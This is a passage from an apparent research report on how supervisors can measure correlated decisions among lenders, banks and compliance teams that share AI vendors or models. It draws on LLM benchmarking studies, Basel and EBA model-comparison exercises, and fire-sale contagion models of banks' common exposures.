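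Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B in Hispanic areas of New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications but only 34.0% of the copies. Even a gap that large would, by itself, produce only a weak correlation. If half of all applicants came from each kind of area and two lenders with this gap otherwise decided independently, the pairwise correlation would be about 0.04.

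The researchers also compared the models' reasons for denial with the lenders' reasons, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons both cited divided by the number at least one cited. If a lender cited only the applicant's debts and a model cited debts and collateral, the similarity would be 0.5. The averages for different models, states and groups ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

Those values are low but hard to interpret. If the lender gives one reason, a model that picks at random from the nine codes will have an average similarity of 0.11, however many it picks. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest similarity largely because it gave 4.5 to 6 reasons per denial, and a model that gives five reasons cannot score above 0.2 against a lender that gives one. The models also lacked facts that lenders normally consider, including credit scores and savings.

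The data cannot show whether a model and a lender would refuse the same people, even though their agreement on reasons was low. The lenders had denied every application, and phi is undefined when one side always gives the same answer. A model that denied half the applications at random would have agreed with the lenders about half the time.

A supervisor could learn more by comparing the models with each other. One of the four is a finance-specialised version of another, Llama-3.1-8B, so the supervisor could check whether that pair had a higher phi than the other five. This would be a small test of whether a common base model aligns decisions. It would still be weak evidence about actual lenders, which are more likely to use larger or proprietary models and often have staff review the results. A better test would include approved applications and credit scores, and use the tools lenders have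 actually bought.

The measurement would also have to allow for language models' sensitivity to wording. The HMDA study used settings that always produce the same answer to the same text, but two lenders would probably describe the same applicant differently. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had financial complaints rewritten in different styles with the facts unchanged, then asked three AI systems what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about compensation 2.6–6.3% of the time. Differences this small can lower phi a lot when the outcome is rare. If a model awards money in 9% of cases and two wordings lead to different decisions in 6% of all cases, phi between two firms that use that model is only about 0.63.

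### Missed cases in compliance

Compliance tools monitor transactions for signs of crime, compare names with sanctions lists and check new customers' identities. As in credit, banks would agree on some decisions even without a common vendor. Banks in one country screen against the same official lists, so they should all stop a customer whose name and date of birth match an entry exactly. Vendors' tools matter more when a name is only similar to an entry or a pattern of payments is merely unusual.

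Selective labels are a problem in compliance too, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing alongside credit repayment as a field where they occur. Investigators mostly learn the truth about customers whom a tool has flagged. If the tool passes a money launderer, the bank may never find out, even though missing a launderer is usually a worse mistake than flagging an honest customer.

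Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of misses. An ecologist marks the animals in one catch, releases them, and counts the marked animals in a second catch. If the catches are independent, the population is approximately the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals in both.

Suppose 1,000 illicit customers use two banks, and each bank flags 600 of them. If the banks' tools work independently, both banks will flag 360 of the same customers, and the estimated total will be 600 × 600 / 360 = 1,000. The banks have found 840 different people, so the supervisor correctly concludes that both missed 160.

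Now suppose the banks share a vendor and 500 customers are on both lists. The estimate falls to 600 × 600 / 500 = 720. The banks have found 700 different people, so the supervisor concludes that they missed 20, when they actually missed 300.

| Pairwise correlation | Flagged by both banks | Missed by both | Estimate of those missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 384 | 184 | 122 |
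| 0.3 | 432 | 232 | 65 |
| 0.58 | 500 | 300 | 20 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0 |

*1,000 illicit customers, of whom each bank flags 600.*

As the correlation rises, the banks miss more people but appear to miss fewer.

The supervisor can correct the estimate by using the list from a third bank with an unrelated tool. Suppose that bank also flags 600 of the 1,000, independently of the first two. Merging the first two banks' lists gives 700 people, of whom about 420 will also be on the third bank's list. The estimate is then 700 × 600 / 420 = 1,000 again. To do this, the supervisor has to know which banks share a vendor.

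Even unrelated tools tend to catch the same people, because some criminals are careless. Suppose half of the 1,000 are careless and each bank flags 90% of them but only 30% of the others. Each bank still flags 600 people, but 450 are on both lists, so the estimate is 800. The banks have missed 250 people, but the supervisor thinks they have missed 50. Capture–recapture figures are therefore best read as a lower limit on the number of misses, unless there is good evidence that the tools are independent.

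That reading also requires the lists to contain only confirmed cases. If each bank's list included 100 different innocent people, the first estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,361. Banks mostly report suspicions, and police investigate only some of them, so confirming the lists could take years. A supervisor can avoid the problem by sending every bank invented cases with known answers. Analysing payments across banks could also reveal launderers whom each bank had missed on its own.

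### False alarms in compliance

A false alarm can do lasting harm if it recurs at every bank. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse an account to 1% of honest applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the banks decide independently, all five will refuse about one person in 10 billion. With a pairwise correlation of 0.3, all five will refuse about 500 people per million under the beta-binomial model and about 3,000 per million under the copying model. Someone with the same name as a sanctioned person could be refused by every bank even if each used a different vendor, because they all check the same official list.

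Such refusals are hard to detect, because a bank would rarely learn that a refused applicant was honest. Many countries also restrict what a bank may tell a customer about a suspicion it has reported, so the applicant may not know why every bank refused. A supervisor that links applications across banks should record both the tool's alert and the bank's final decision. If the alerts agree across banks much more often than the decisions do, staff are correcting some of the tool's mistakes.

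A supervisor could save effort by starting with the vendors that serve the most banks, but regulators have published little about how concentrated the market for compliance software is. The available market shares come mostly from vendors and market-research firms, and shares of revenue don't show how many customers each tool screens. Even an accurate count of vendors could understate the concentration, because competing screening products may license the same database of sanctioned people and politicians, much as FICO and VantageScore both use the credit bureaus' files. A supervisor should ask each bank who supplies its data as well as its software, and whether it has changed the software's default settings.

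## What do tests on identical cases reveal about shared models?

A supervisor can directly measure how often firms make the same decisions by giving every firm the same cases and comparing the answers. Even a complete list of every firm's suppliers would not show this. Using the same cases also avoids two problems with real records, in which firms see different applicants and people stop applying once a firm accepts them.

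Systems tested on identical cases will still sometimes agree because they are right. Two competent lenders, for example, will both refuse an applicant who plainly cannot repay. Researchers have accounted for this by counting only mistakes, or by subtracting the response that the facts of the case justify.

### Shared training data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on the same records generally shared more failures than models trained on separate samples. The models in each set predicted different things about the same people. For 1,000 German credit contracts, one model predicted whether the loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the amount exceeded 2,000. For US census records, one model predicted a person's employment, another income, and a third health insurance. The researchers divided the share of people whom every model got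 wrong by the share expected if the models had failed independently.

Several models might fail the same person because that person is hard to predict, or because the models learned the same quirks from the same records. Hard-to-predict people were equally common whether or not the models shared records, so a consistent difference between the two settings must come from sharing records. The ratios were unstable, though, because they depend on the few people whom all the models failed.

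The two settings also converged as the samples grew. Large samples from one population contain nearly the same information, so two vendors that each train on millions of credit files could make similar mistakes even if they share no files. A supervisor therefore can't take separate datasets as proof that the vendors' mistakes are independent.

The results for foundation models were mixed. Image classifiers trained from scratch shared more failures than those adapted from one foundation model, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the foundation model's much larger training set kept the adapted classifiers from learning the peculiarities of the small dataset used to adapt them.

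For text, the researchers adapted one language model to four tasks. Retraining only the final layer again led to the most shared failures. But a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged led to about as many shared failures as one that adjusted every parameter, so the proportion of a base model that two vendors leave untouched is a poor guide to how similar their products will be. The text results are weaker evidence, because the tasks used unrelated material such as film reviews and news articles. The tasks had no people in common, so the researchers could compare failure rates only by gender.

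In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested commercial systems on text, images and speech, and found that some people were misclassified by every available system. When one system improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. Ross and colleagues cite the study as evidence that shared model families produce homogeneous outcomes. But some inputs, such as blurred photographs, are hard for any system and could produce the same pattern even if the systems had no component in common.

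### Do language models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues compared far more models. They used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the ratings 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Every pair of models in the group of 349 chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce, as did 97.5% of pairs in the group of 71.

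The table shows how large the provider, architecture and accuracy effects mentioned earlier are. It starts from a typical pair of models from different companies and gives the change associated with each characteristic.

| | 349 models, questions | 71 models, questions | 20 models, résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (not significant) |
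| Same base architecture | +0.08 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

*For questions, the figures are rates of agreement when both models are wrong. For résumés, they are correlations between the models' deviations from human ratings.*

In two of the three datasets, accuracy mattered several times as much as having the same developer. One reason may be that better models tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth, as Kim and colleagues point out. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake. The link with accuracy may therefore overstate how much good models share real flaws.

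Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market using 60 real résumés. All the firms in a market had the same job description, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get none (0.75²⁰). When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, roughly the share that five or six firms choosing at random would have excluded.

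Using different models therefore helped a great deal, although the decisions were still far from independent. Choosing all the models from one company, or only the latest model from each of five companies, excluded slightly more people than a random mix but far fewer than a single model did. Some of the 20% may also have been unsuitable for the job, since every firm was filling the same role.

The researchers then let each firm hire one person and each applicant accept one offer. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants whom human raters scored highest were less likely to find a job than when the firms used a mix of models. But the applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when firms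 chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

A supervisor could look for that pattern in real markets by checking how much each additional application improves a person's chances. People who send many applications have often already been rejected, so the supervisor would need to adjust for that.

### Non-corrective correlation

Ross and colleagues did not need an answer key for the trading experiment described earlier, because they knew the asset's true value. The residuals they compared come from dividing each model's trade into two parts:

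trade = λ × (true value − price) + r

The first part is corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value. If an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is the share of the model's purchase that responds to the $20 gap. Models can differ in their sensitivity to the gap, λ. The remainder, r, is non-corrective but not necessarily a mistake.

When many models trade, their non-corrective trades cancel out if they are independent but add up if they are correlated. These trades were more strongly correlated among capable models. The models' general capability and whether they shared a provider explained 48% to 58% of the differences between pairs of models, depending on the measure of capability.

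The researchers conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company, so deploying models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. If that held for firms' decisions, a supervisor could learn little about their correlation by counting vendors.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but reports results for only seven, so only three of the 21 pairs can share a provider. The two measures of capability also give very different rankings for gpt-5.4-nano, which is second from bottom on a test of knowledge and reasoning but third from top in people's preferences between chatbots.

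Erratic models could produce the same result, because a weak model whose answers vary a lot from run to run will have a low correlation with any other model, whatever the two have in common. Ross and colleagues averaged five runs per scenario, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

The experiment also compared only different models, whereas clients of one AI vendor may run the same one. Two firms that use one model with the same instructions will agree almost completely, apart from random variation. In the hiring simulation, such agreement raised the share of applicants excluded from 20% to 75%. The finding about providers therefore suggests that switching between capable foundation models may achieve less than a supervisor would hope, but it does not show that sharing a model is harmless.

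### How bank supervisors already test models

Supervisors have given banks identical cases for more than a decade. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and supervisors worried that two banks with the same risks could arrive at very different amounts. They began to run hypothetical portfolio exercises, in which every bank applies its model to the same invented holdings. A reference portfolio is the equivalent for decisions, a fixed set of test cases that a supervisor gives to every firm to compare their answers.

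The Basel Committee's July 2013 report, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, covers loans. The committee, an international group of bank supervisors, gave 32 banks a list of governments, banks and 1,287 companies. For each borrower on the list to which it had actual exposure, a bank estimated the likelihood of default and, if its approach called for it, how much it would lose. The committee limited the exercise to actual exposures to make sure that the estimates were the ones banks really used.

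The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The committee calculated how much the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets would change for a bank with a ratio of 10% if it replaced its own estimates for these borrowers with the median bank's. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%. For the outliers, it would have moved by up to about two percentage points.

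Correlation between lenders' decisions about the same person depends more on whether they rank applicants alike than on whether they assign the same risk levels, because when lenders with identical rankings set different cut-offs, anyone refused by a lenient lender is also refused by the stricter ones. However, the banks' agreement need not have come from their models. Slightly more than half of the companies had a rating from Standard & Poor's, Moody's or Fitch, so the banks could have relied on the same published ratings.

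The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, runs a similar exercise every year for trading risk. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) compares 43 banks' models and measures dispersion as (Q3 − Q1)/(Q3 + Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the banks' answers. If a quarter of banks put a portfolio's risk below €80 million and a quarter put it above €106 million, the dispersion is 14%.

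That was the average dispersion in 2025 for value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. In 2021 it was 27%. In 2025, dispersion averaged 27% for a version of value at risk calibrated to a past crisis and 43% for the charge that covers defaults and downgrades.

The EBA's announcement of the results, which Hungary's central bank published as MNB (2026), presents the consistency of banks' models as progress. For a supervisor concerned about monoculture, the same trend could be a warning. The Basel Committee's December 2013 report on trading risk, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, found that the capital requirements implied by 17 banks' models had a standard deviation of 24% to 30% of the mean for the most diversified portfolios. It called for less variation but also described some diversity as desirable, because banks that all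 modelled risk in the same way could create more instability.

The exercises could make banks more alike. The EBA sends national supervisors a list of outliers, which gives a bank a reason to move towards the median. If every bank adopted the same flawed model from one vendor, dispersion would fall to zero and the results would look like an improvement. A supervisor could use the banks' answers to check whether those with a common vendor err in the same direction on the same portfolios.

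Unclear instructions can also create false disagreement. Between 2024 and 2025, the dispersion in banks' valuations of foreign-exchange instruments fell from 19% to 3%, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record one type of contract, so banks were no longer valuing different things. Lenders that interpret an ambiguous test application differently would likewise appear more independent than they are.

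### A protocol for firms' decisions

A supervisor could adapt these exercises to lending, hiring or compliance in six steps.

1. **Choose cases from every level of difficulty.** The core should be real past cases with the identifying details removed, and many of them should be borderline. A study of mortgage decisions by Bowen, Price and colleagues, in *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, offers a way to make such cases. The researchers showed a language model each loan in six versions, combining two races with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. A supervisor could raise the score in smaller steps and record the point at which each firm's answer changes. Firms that run the same model with the same cut-off should change their answers at the same point.

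2. **Include cases where agreement cannot come from being right.** Some cases should have known answers, such as loans that borrowers repaid or invented launderers. Others should come in pairs that are identical on the merits but differ in wording or layout. If two firms both refuse one version and accept the other, sound judgement cannot be the reason.

3. **Run each firm's whole process.** The firm should handle each case as it would handle a customer's, using its own data, rules, cut-offs and staff. An invented applicant has no credit file, so the supervisor must supply one. The firm should report the vendor's score, the tool's recommendation and the final decision separately, so that the supervisor can see how much independence its rules and staff add. In the December 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee used intermediate results in a similar way. It recalculated the banks' figures with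 common assumptions and found that about a third of the variation disappeared.

4. **Record every version.** The record should cover the vendor's product, any foundation model underneath it, the settings, the instructions and the cut-offs. All the firms should run the cases within a few days of each other. Otherwise, an update between one firm's run and another's will look like a difference between the firms.

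5. **Repeat the runs.** As with replayed cases, each firm should answer every case several times, because random variation makes firms look more independent than their models are.

6. **Score the answers by level of difficulty.** The supervisor should calculate pairwise correlations, and the share of cases that every firm refused, separately for the easy and the borderline cases. It can then compare pairs of firms with and without a common vendor.

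The mix of cases in a test can determine the result. Suppose a test contains 100 applicants whom any lender would refuse, 700 whom any lender would accept and 200 who are borderline. Two lenders with unrelated models each refuse half of the borderline group, independently. Each refuses 200 people in total, and 150 of them are the same people. The phi coefficient is 0.69 for the whole test but zero for the borderline cases. If the lenders shared a model and a cut-off, both values would be 1, so the borderline cases distinguish shared models from unrelated ones far more clearly.

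Using more borderline cases also makes the estimate more precise. With 200, a true correlation of zero could easily produce a measured correlation anywhere between −0.14 and 0.14. With 600, the range shrinks to about −0.08 to 0.08. But such a test has a larger share of borderline cases than the real market, so to estimate how many people every firm would refuse, the supervisor has to weight each type of case by how common it is among actual applicants.

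Running each case several times separates randomness in a model's answers from disagreement between firms. Suppose two lenders use the same model, and half of the variation in its answers is random. If each lender runs every case once, the correlation between their results will be only 0.5. It rises to 0.83 if each averages five runs and to 0.95 with 20 runs. The correlation in this example is m/(m + 1), where m is the number of runs each lender averages.

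A supervisor can also correct for randomness with fewer runs, by running each firm's system twice and measuring the correlation between its two sets of decisions. The supervisor then divides the correlation between the two firms by the square root of the product of those two correlations. In the example, this gives 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1, which reveals the common model.

The corrected correlation is better for finding a shared cause, while the uncorrected one is better for estimating how many people are refused by every firm. A real applicant usually gets one run at each firm, and an approval counts even if it came by chance.

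The scores are a starting point for investigation. After the loan exercise, the Basel Committee's teams visited 12 of the 32 banks and learned, for example, that some outliers had applied estimates from medium-sized companies to very large ones. The committee warned that outliers are not necessarily wrong. High agreement also needs follow-up, because two firms might agree for good reasons.

### Where test results can mislead

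Firms and vendors may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A vendor might notice that 20 clients have sent it the same 1,000 unusual applicants in one week. If it wanted its clients to look independent, it could add random variation to their scores. Repeating the test would expose this, because each firm's results for the same applicant would vary between runs. Giving each client a slightly different model for the test cases alone would be harder to detect. The supervisor can make the test cases harder to recognize by spreading them through the firms' normal flow of applications and replacing many of them each time.

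Test cases may not represent a firm's customers. The loan exercise covered, on average, 44% of the participating banks' exposure to governments but less than 10% of their exposure to companies, because the committee had to choose borrowers common to many banks. The EBA has added simpler instruments since 2019 because its portfolios were less relevant to smaller banks. A fixed set of mortgage applications would have the same weakness for a lender that specialises in self-employed borrowers.

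Tests on identical files may also exaggerate correlation, because lenders that buy credit files from different bureaus make more independent decisions. If few people apply to both lenders, few will be refused by both, even if the correlation on test cases is very high. The Basel Committee similarly said of its trading exercise that hypothetical portfolios show potential rather than actual variation.

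Results can also go out of date because vendors sometimes change their models without notice. To detect this, a supervisor could have firms rerun a small set of secret cases every month. If a firm's system always gives the same answer to the same case, a single different answer shows that something has changed. If the system is partly random, the supervisor has to know how often its answers normally change. With 300 cases and a normal rate of 2%, about six answers would change each month, and anything from two to eleven would be normal. An update that altered another 5% of answers would raise the total to about 20.

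A test of the vendor's tool alone, like a replay of old cases, overstates the correlation between firms' decisions because it leaves out staff overrides. Suppose two lenders use the same tool, and staff at each override it with their own independent judgement in 10% of cases, without changing the overall refusal rate. The correlation between the lenders' decisions falls from 1 to 0.81 (0.9²), or to 0.49 if staff override the tool in 30% of cases. A test of the whole process could understate the usual correlation, because staff who know that a supervisor is watching may review test cases more carefully than real ones. The supervisor can check for this by comparing the override rate in the test with the rate in the firm's ordinary files.

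### Exposing an undisclosed base model

A firm may not know which foundation model its vendor uses, and the vendor may not want to say, but tests on identical cases can provide evidence. Kim and colleagues found that two models on a public leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Even two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built from the other, agreed on only 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

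Both models were wrong on about 22% of the 14,042 questions (roughly 3,100), and they gave different wrong answers to only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models.

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models have a common origin than shared right answers are. Any two good models will agree on most right answers, but a question with four options has three wrong ones, and unrelated models are less likely to choose the same one.

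Two models' agreement should be compared with that of the most similar pairs known to be unrelated, because capable models tend to agree on wrong answers anyway. If those pairs give the same wrong answer in 80% of the cases both get wrong, two unrelated models would agree on about 72 to 88 of 100 such cases. Agreement on 99 would be very hard to explain by capability alone.

A near-perfect match between two models' answers does not show how the models are related. One could be a renamed copy of the other, or both could be versions of a third. The leaderboard might have recorded one model's answers under two names. But the match would justify asking both vendors for documents, and a supervisor with legal powers could require them to answer.

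Agreement on mistakes is uninformative for yes-or-no decisions, as explained earlier, but the supervisor could compare scores, stated reasons or interest rates. It could also use the pairs of applications that differ only in wording, since rewording alone can change a model's decision, as it did in Priest's experiment with financial complaints.

Suppose a supervisor sends two lenders 1,000 reworded pairs, and each lender's decision changes on 50 of them. If the changes are unrelated, the lenders should have only two or three of those pairs in common. If they have 30 in common, a shared model is a likely explanation. Some applicants are so borderline that rewording might change any system's decision, so the supervisor should again compare the result with lenders whose models are known to be unrelated.

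Different answers on the test cases are weaker evidence of separate base models than matching answers are of a shared one. A vendor may have retrained the base model extensively, given it different instructions or combined it with other software, and each lender adds its own rules. Two products built on the same model could therefore answer quite differently and still share a weakness that appears only in rare cases, or change at the same time when the developer updates that model. A supervisor would need the vendors' own records to rule out a common base.

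## What can be borrowed from the measurement of banks' common exposures?

Supervisors that want to know how closely firms' decisions agree can learn from financial-stability analysts, who face a similar problem with banks. The analysts know at least roughly what each bank owns and want to estimate how badly one bank's trouble could hurt another when the two have no contract with each other.

*Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) distinguishes two ways trouble spreads between banks. One bank can fail to pay what it owes another, a risk both can see in their contracts. Or a bank that needs cash can sell assets in a hurry, which lowers their price and causes losses for every other holder. Analysts call a holding or dependence that several institutions share a common exposure. A bank's books show what it holds but not who else holds it, so this link is as hard for banks to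 see as a shared vendor is for its clients.

### Overlapping portfolios

The method starts from a matrix with a row for each bank and a column for each asset. Here is a small one, in billions of euros:

| | Bond X | Bond Y | Bond Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bank B | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two rows are. The analyst multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For these banks, the similarity is 2,500 / (70.7 × 70.7) = 0.5. It is 1 if two banks hold the same assets in the same proportions, and 0 if they hold no assets in common.

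Large banks' holdings overlap somewhat by chance. If one bank holds 400 of 1,000 securities and another holds 500, they will have about 200 in common even if each chose at random. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) therefore keeps only the overlaps that a null model of the network cannot explain. Firms' shared refusals can similarly be compared with the number expected if the firms decided independently.

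Overlap also matters only if sales move prices. If Bond Y trades in such a deep market that Bank A could sell its whole holding without affecting the price, the sale would cause Bank B no loss, although the banks' cosine similarity is still 0.5. *Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018) makes this point about simply linking banks that hold the same asset. The links measure risk only after the analyst adds the effect of sales on prices.

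### A fire sale, step by step

Greenwood and colleagues' model, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015, adds that effect. *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk* (Duarte and Eisenbach, 2013) sets out the model in five steps. Suppose Banks A and B each have €90 billion of debt and €10 billion of equity, and selling €1 billion of any bond lowers its price by 0.2%.

1. **Initial shock.** Bond X loses 4% of its value.
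2. **Direct losses.** Bank A loses €2 billion, so its equity falls to €8 billion and its ratio of debt to equity rises from 9 to 11.25. Bank B loses nothing.
3. **Asset sales.** The model assumes that banks return to their original ratio by selling assets and repaying debt. The amount is the loss times the ratio, or €18 billion, which leaves Bank A with €72 billion of debt and €8 billion of equity. It also assumes that banks sell everything in proportion, so Bank A sells €9 billion of X and €9 billion of Y.
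4. **Price impact.** Both prices fall by 1.8%.
5. **Spillover losses.** Bank B loses €0.9 billion on Bond Y, or 9% of its equity, although it never owned any of Bond X. Bank A loses another €1.8 billion on its original holdings.

The spillovers total €2.7 billion, or 13.5% of the two banks' combined equity. Greenwood and colleagues call this percentage aggregate vulnerability, which excludes the direct loss. They call each bank's contribution to it "systemicness", and here Bank A contributes all of it.

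The loss that bank j's sales cause bank i, as a share of i's equity, is

rⱼ × bⱼ × aⱼ × (1 + bᵢ) × Σₖ lₖ mᵢₖ mⱼₖ

where rⱼ is the percentage loss on j's assets, aⱼ is the value of those assets, bᵢ and bⱼ are the ratios of debt to equity, lₖ is the price impact of selling asset k, and mᵢₖ is the share of bank i's portfolio in that asset. For the example, this is 0.02 × 9 × 100 × 10 × 0.0005 = 9%. The sum at the end is the overlap between the two portfolios, weighted by how hard each asset is to sell.

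Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to the 90 largest banks in the European Union, using data on their holdings of 42 kinds of asset that the EBA had published after its 2011 stress tests. They assumed that the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half their value. The banks' direct and indirect losses had a rank correlation of only 0.14, so a bank that looked safe on its own figures could still be in danger from other banks' sales.

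The estimated spillovers came to 285% of the banks' combined equity, which shows how strong the assumption of immediate sales is. Still, the model's indirect losses accounted for some of the actual fall in bank shares. Listed European banks' shares fell by 54% on average between the end of 2009 and September 2011, and indirect losses accounted for 8% of the differences between banks in the size of the fall.

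### Slower sales and thresholds

In a 2019 revision of their paper, Duarte and Eisenbach allow banks to move only part of the way back to a target ratio, at a speed that can change from quarter to quarter. If Bank A made up only half the gap, it would sell €9 billion instead of €18 billion, and Bank B's loss would halve. When they applied this version to US bank holding companies from 1999 to 2016, they found that aggregate vulnerability began to rise quickly in 2004 and peaked in 2008 at three times its initial level. It rose because banks had become larger and more indebted, because they sold assets faster, and because the hardest-to-sell assets had become concentrated in large banks with a lot of debt.

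Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, doubt that a bank under stress would sell assets at a loss just to keep its ratio of assets to equity steady. In their model, banks sell only when losses push them past a limit, such as a regulator's cap on that ratio. In the example, if Bank A may hold assets worth up to 15 times its equity, it sells nothing after a 4% fall in Bond X, €6 billion after an 8% fall, and €34 billion after a 12% fall. In the original model, it sells €18 billion, €36 billion and €54 billion after the same falls.

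Cont and Schaanning found in EBA data that contagion was considerable once a shock passed a tipping point, which was large but not extreme. In their stress scenarios, fire sales caused more than 35% of total losses. Many banks also had significant indirect exposure to mortgages in countries where they did not lend.

Thresholds probably matter for AI vendors' clients too. Suppose several lenders use the same model, which slightly underrates risk, and each lender reviews it only when losses pass an internal limit. Their lending could look unrelated for years, and then they could all tighten it within a few weeks.

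### What market prices miss

A supervisor without data on banks' holdings can use share prices instead. The best-known measure, CoVaR, is the value at risk of the whole financial system (the loss that it should exceed only rarely) when a particular bank is in distress. The change from normal times indicates how much that bank adds to the system's risk. Other measures instead estimate how much a bank loses when the whole market falls.

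These measures are quick to calculate and need no confidential data. *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (Duong, Moneta and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation covering more than a century of US crises that found such measures consistently predicted which institutions would prove vulnerable. But the measures generally do not identify how trouble passes from one bank to another, and they may mostly capture ordinary market risk. Two banks' shares can fall together because investors expect a recession, even if the banks hold entirely different assets.

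Duarte and Eisenbach point out that volatility tends to be unusually low just before a crisis, so measures based on prices can also look reassuring while banks' exposures are building up. They replicated 35 existing measures of systemic risk, and only four captured the slow build-up before 2008.

Correlated share prices do not always mean greater danger, either. Suppose that one bank holds €100 billion of a bond that falls by 4%, and another holds €100 billion of a bond that does not fall. Selling €1 billion lowers the first bond's price by 0.3% and the second's by 0.1%. If both banks keep their debt at nine times their equity, the first sells €36 billion and the spillovers total €10.8 billion. If each bank had held half of each bond, they would have sold less of the first bond, which is harder to sell, and the spillovers would have been €7.2 billion. But a measure based on the correlation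 of the banks' returns would have indicated more risk, because their portfolios would have been identical.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the industry's history reported record losses. The losses were concentrated among quantitative funds, which use computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. The bank's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", as quoted in Khandani and Lo's first paper on the episode.

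Khandani and Lo (2008) argue in their second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then sold too. The original cause probably had nothing to do with shares.

Khandani and Lo could not check this directly because funds do not disclose their positions, so they built five simulated portfolios from well-known ways of ranking shares, such as comparing a company's price with its book value or its earnings. They followed these portfolios through about 805 million trades in 1,500 US companies between July and September. The three portfolios that bought apparently cheap shares lost value steadily throughout July. Khandani and Lo traced the main sell-off to the morning of 6 August, and a shorter one to 1 August between 10:45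 and 11:30.

A supervisor with access to every fund's holdings in June could have calculated how much they overlapped before anyone lost money. Khandani and Lo had to infer the overlap afterwards from the pattern of losses, and they call their evidence indirect and their hypotheses speculative. They wrote in their first paper that some professionals who were directly involved knew what had happened, but by the second they believed that even these people might not have understood the wider situation.

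A list of vendors would probably not have helped, because in Khandani and Lo's account the funds chose shares in similar ways, which any fund could have taken from published research. Lenders that train their own models on similar data could also become alike without sharing a vendor.

Khandani and Lo's method could still be useful where a supervisor cannot get firms' records. The supervisor could run a vendor's standard model, with the default settings, on a fixed sample of applicants before and after each update, and check whether lenders' published approval rates change in line with the model's results. As in 2007, the evidence would be indirect.

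### From assets to vendors

The supervisor can apply the same method by replacing assets with vendors, so that each row of the matrix shows what share of a firm's cases each vendor's tool decides. A firm's own model counts as a vendor with one client. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) built such a network of banks and AI vendors, but it used entirely synthetic data and studied compromised vendors rather than correlated decisions.

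The supervisor also needs a second matrix, R, which holds the correlation between each pair of vendors' decisions on the same cases. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the rows for firms i and j, the expected pairwise correlation between the firms' decisions is

sᵢ′ R sⱼ = Σᵤ Σᵥ sᵢᵤ Rᵤᵥ sⱼᵥ

The supervisor averages the correlations over every pairing of a vendor that firm i might use for an applicant with one that firm j might use, weighting each pairing by how often it occurs. The formula assumes that all the tools refuse the same share of applicants and that firms do not choose a tool based on the applicant, and it ignores staff who overrule the tool.

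Suppose one lender sends 70% of its applications to vendor A and 30% to vendor B, and another sends 20% to A and 80% to B. The chance that the same vendor judges an applicant at both lenders is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If the two vendors' decisions are unrelated, 0.38 is also the expected correlation between the lenders' decisions. If the vendors' decisions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the 62% chance that different vendors judge the applicant adds 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, for a total of 0.69.

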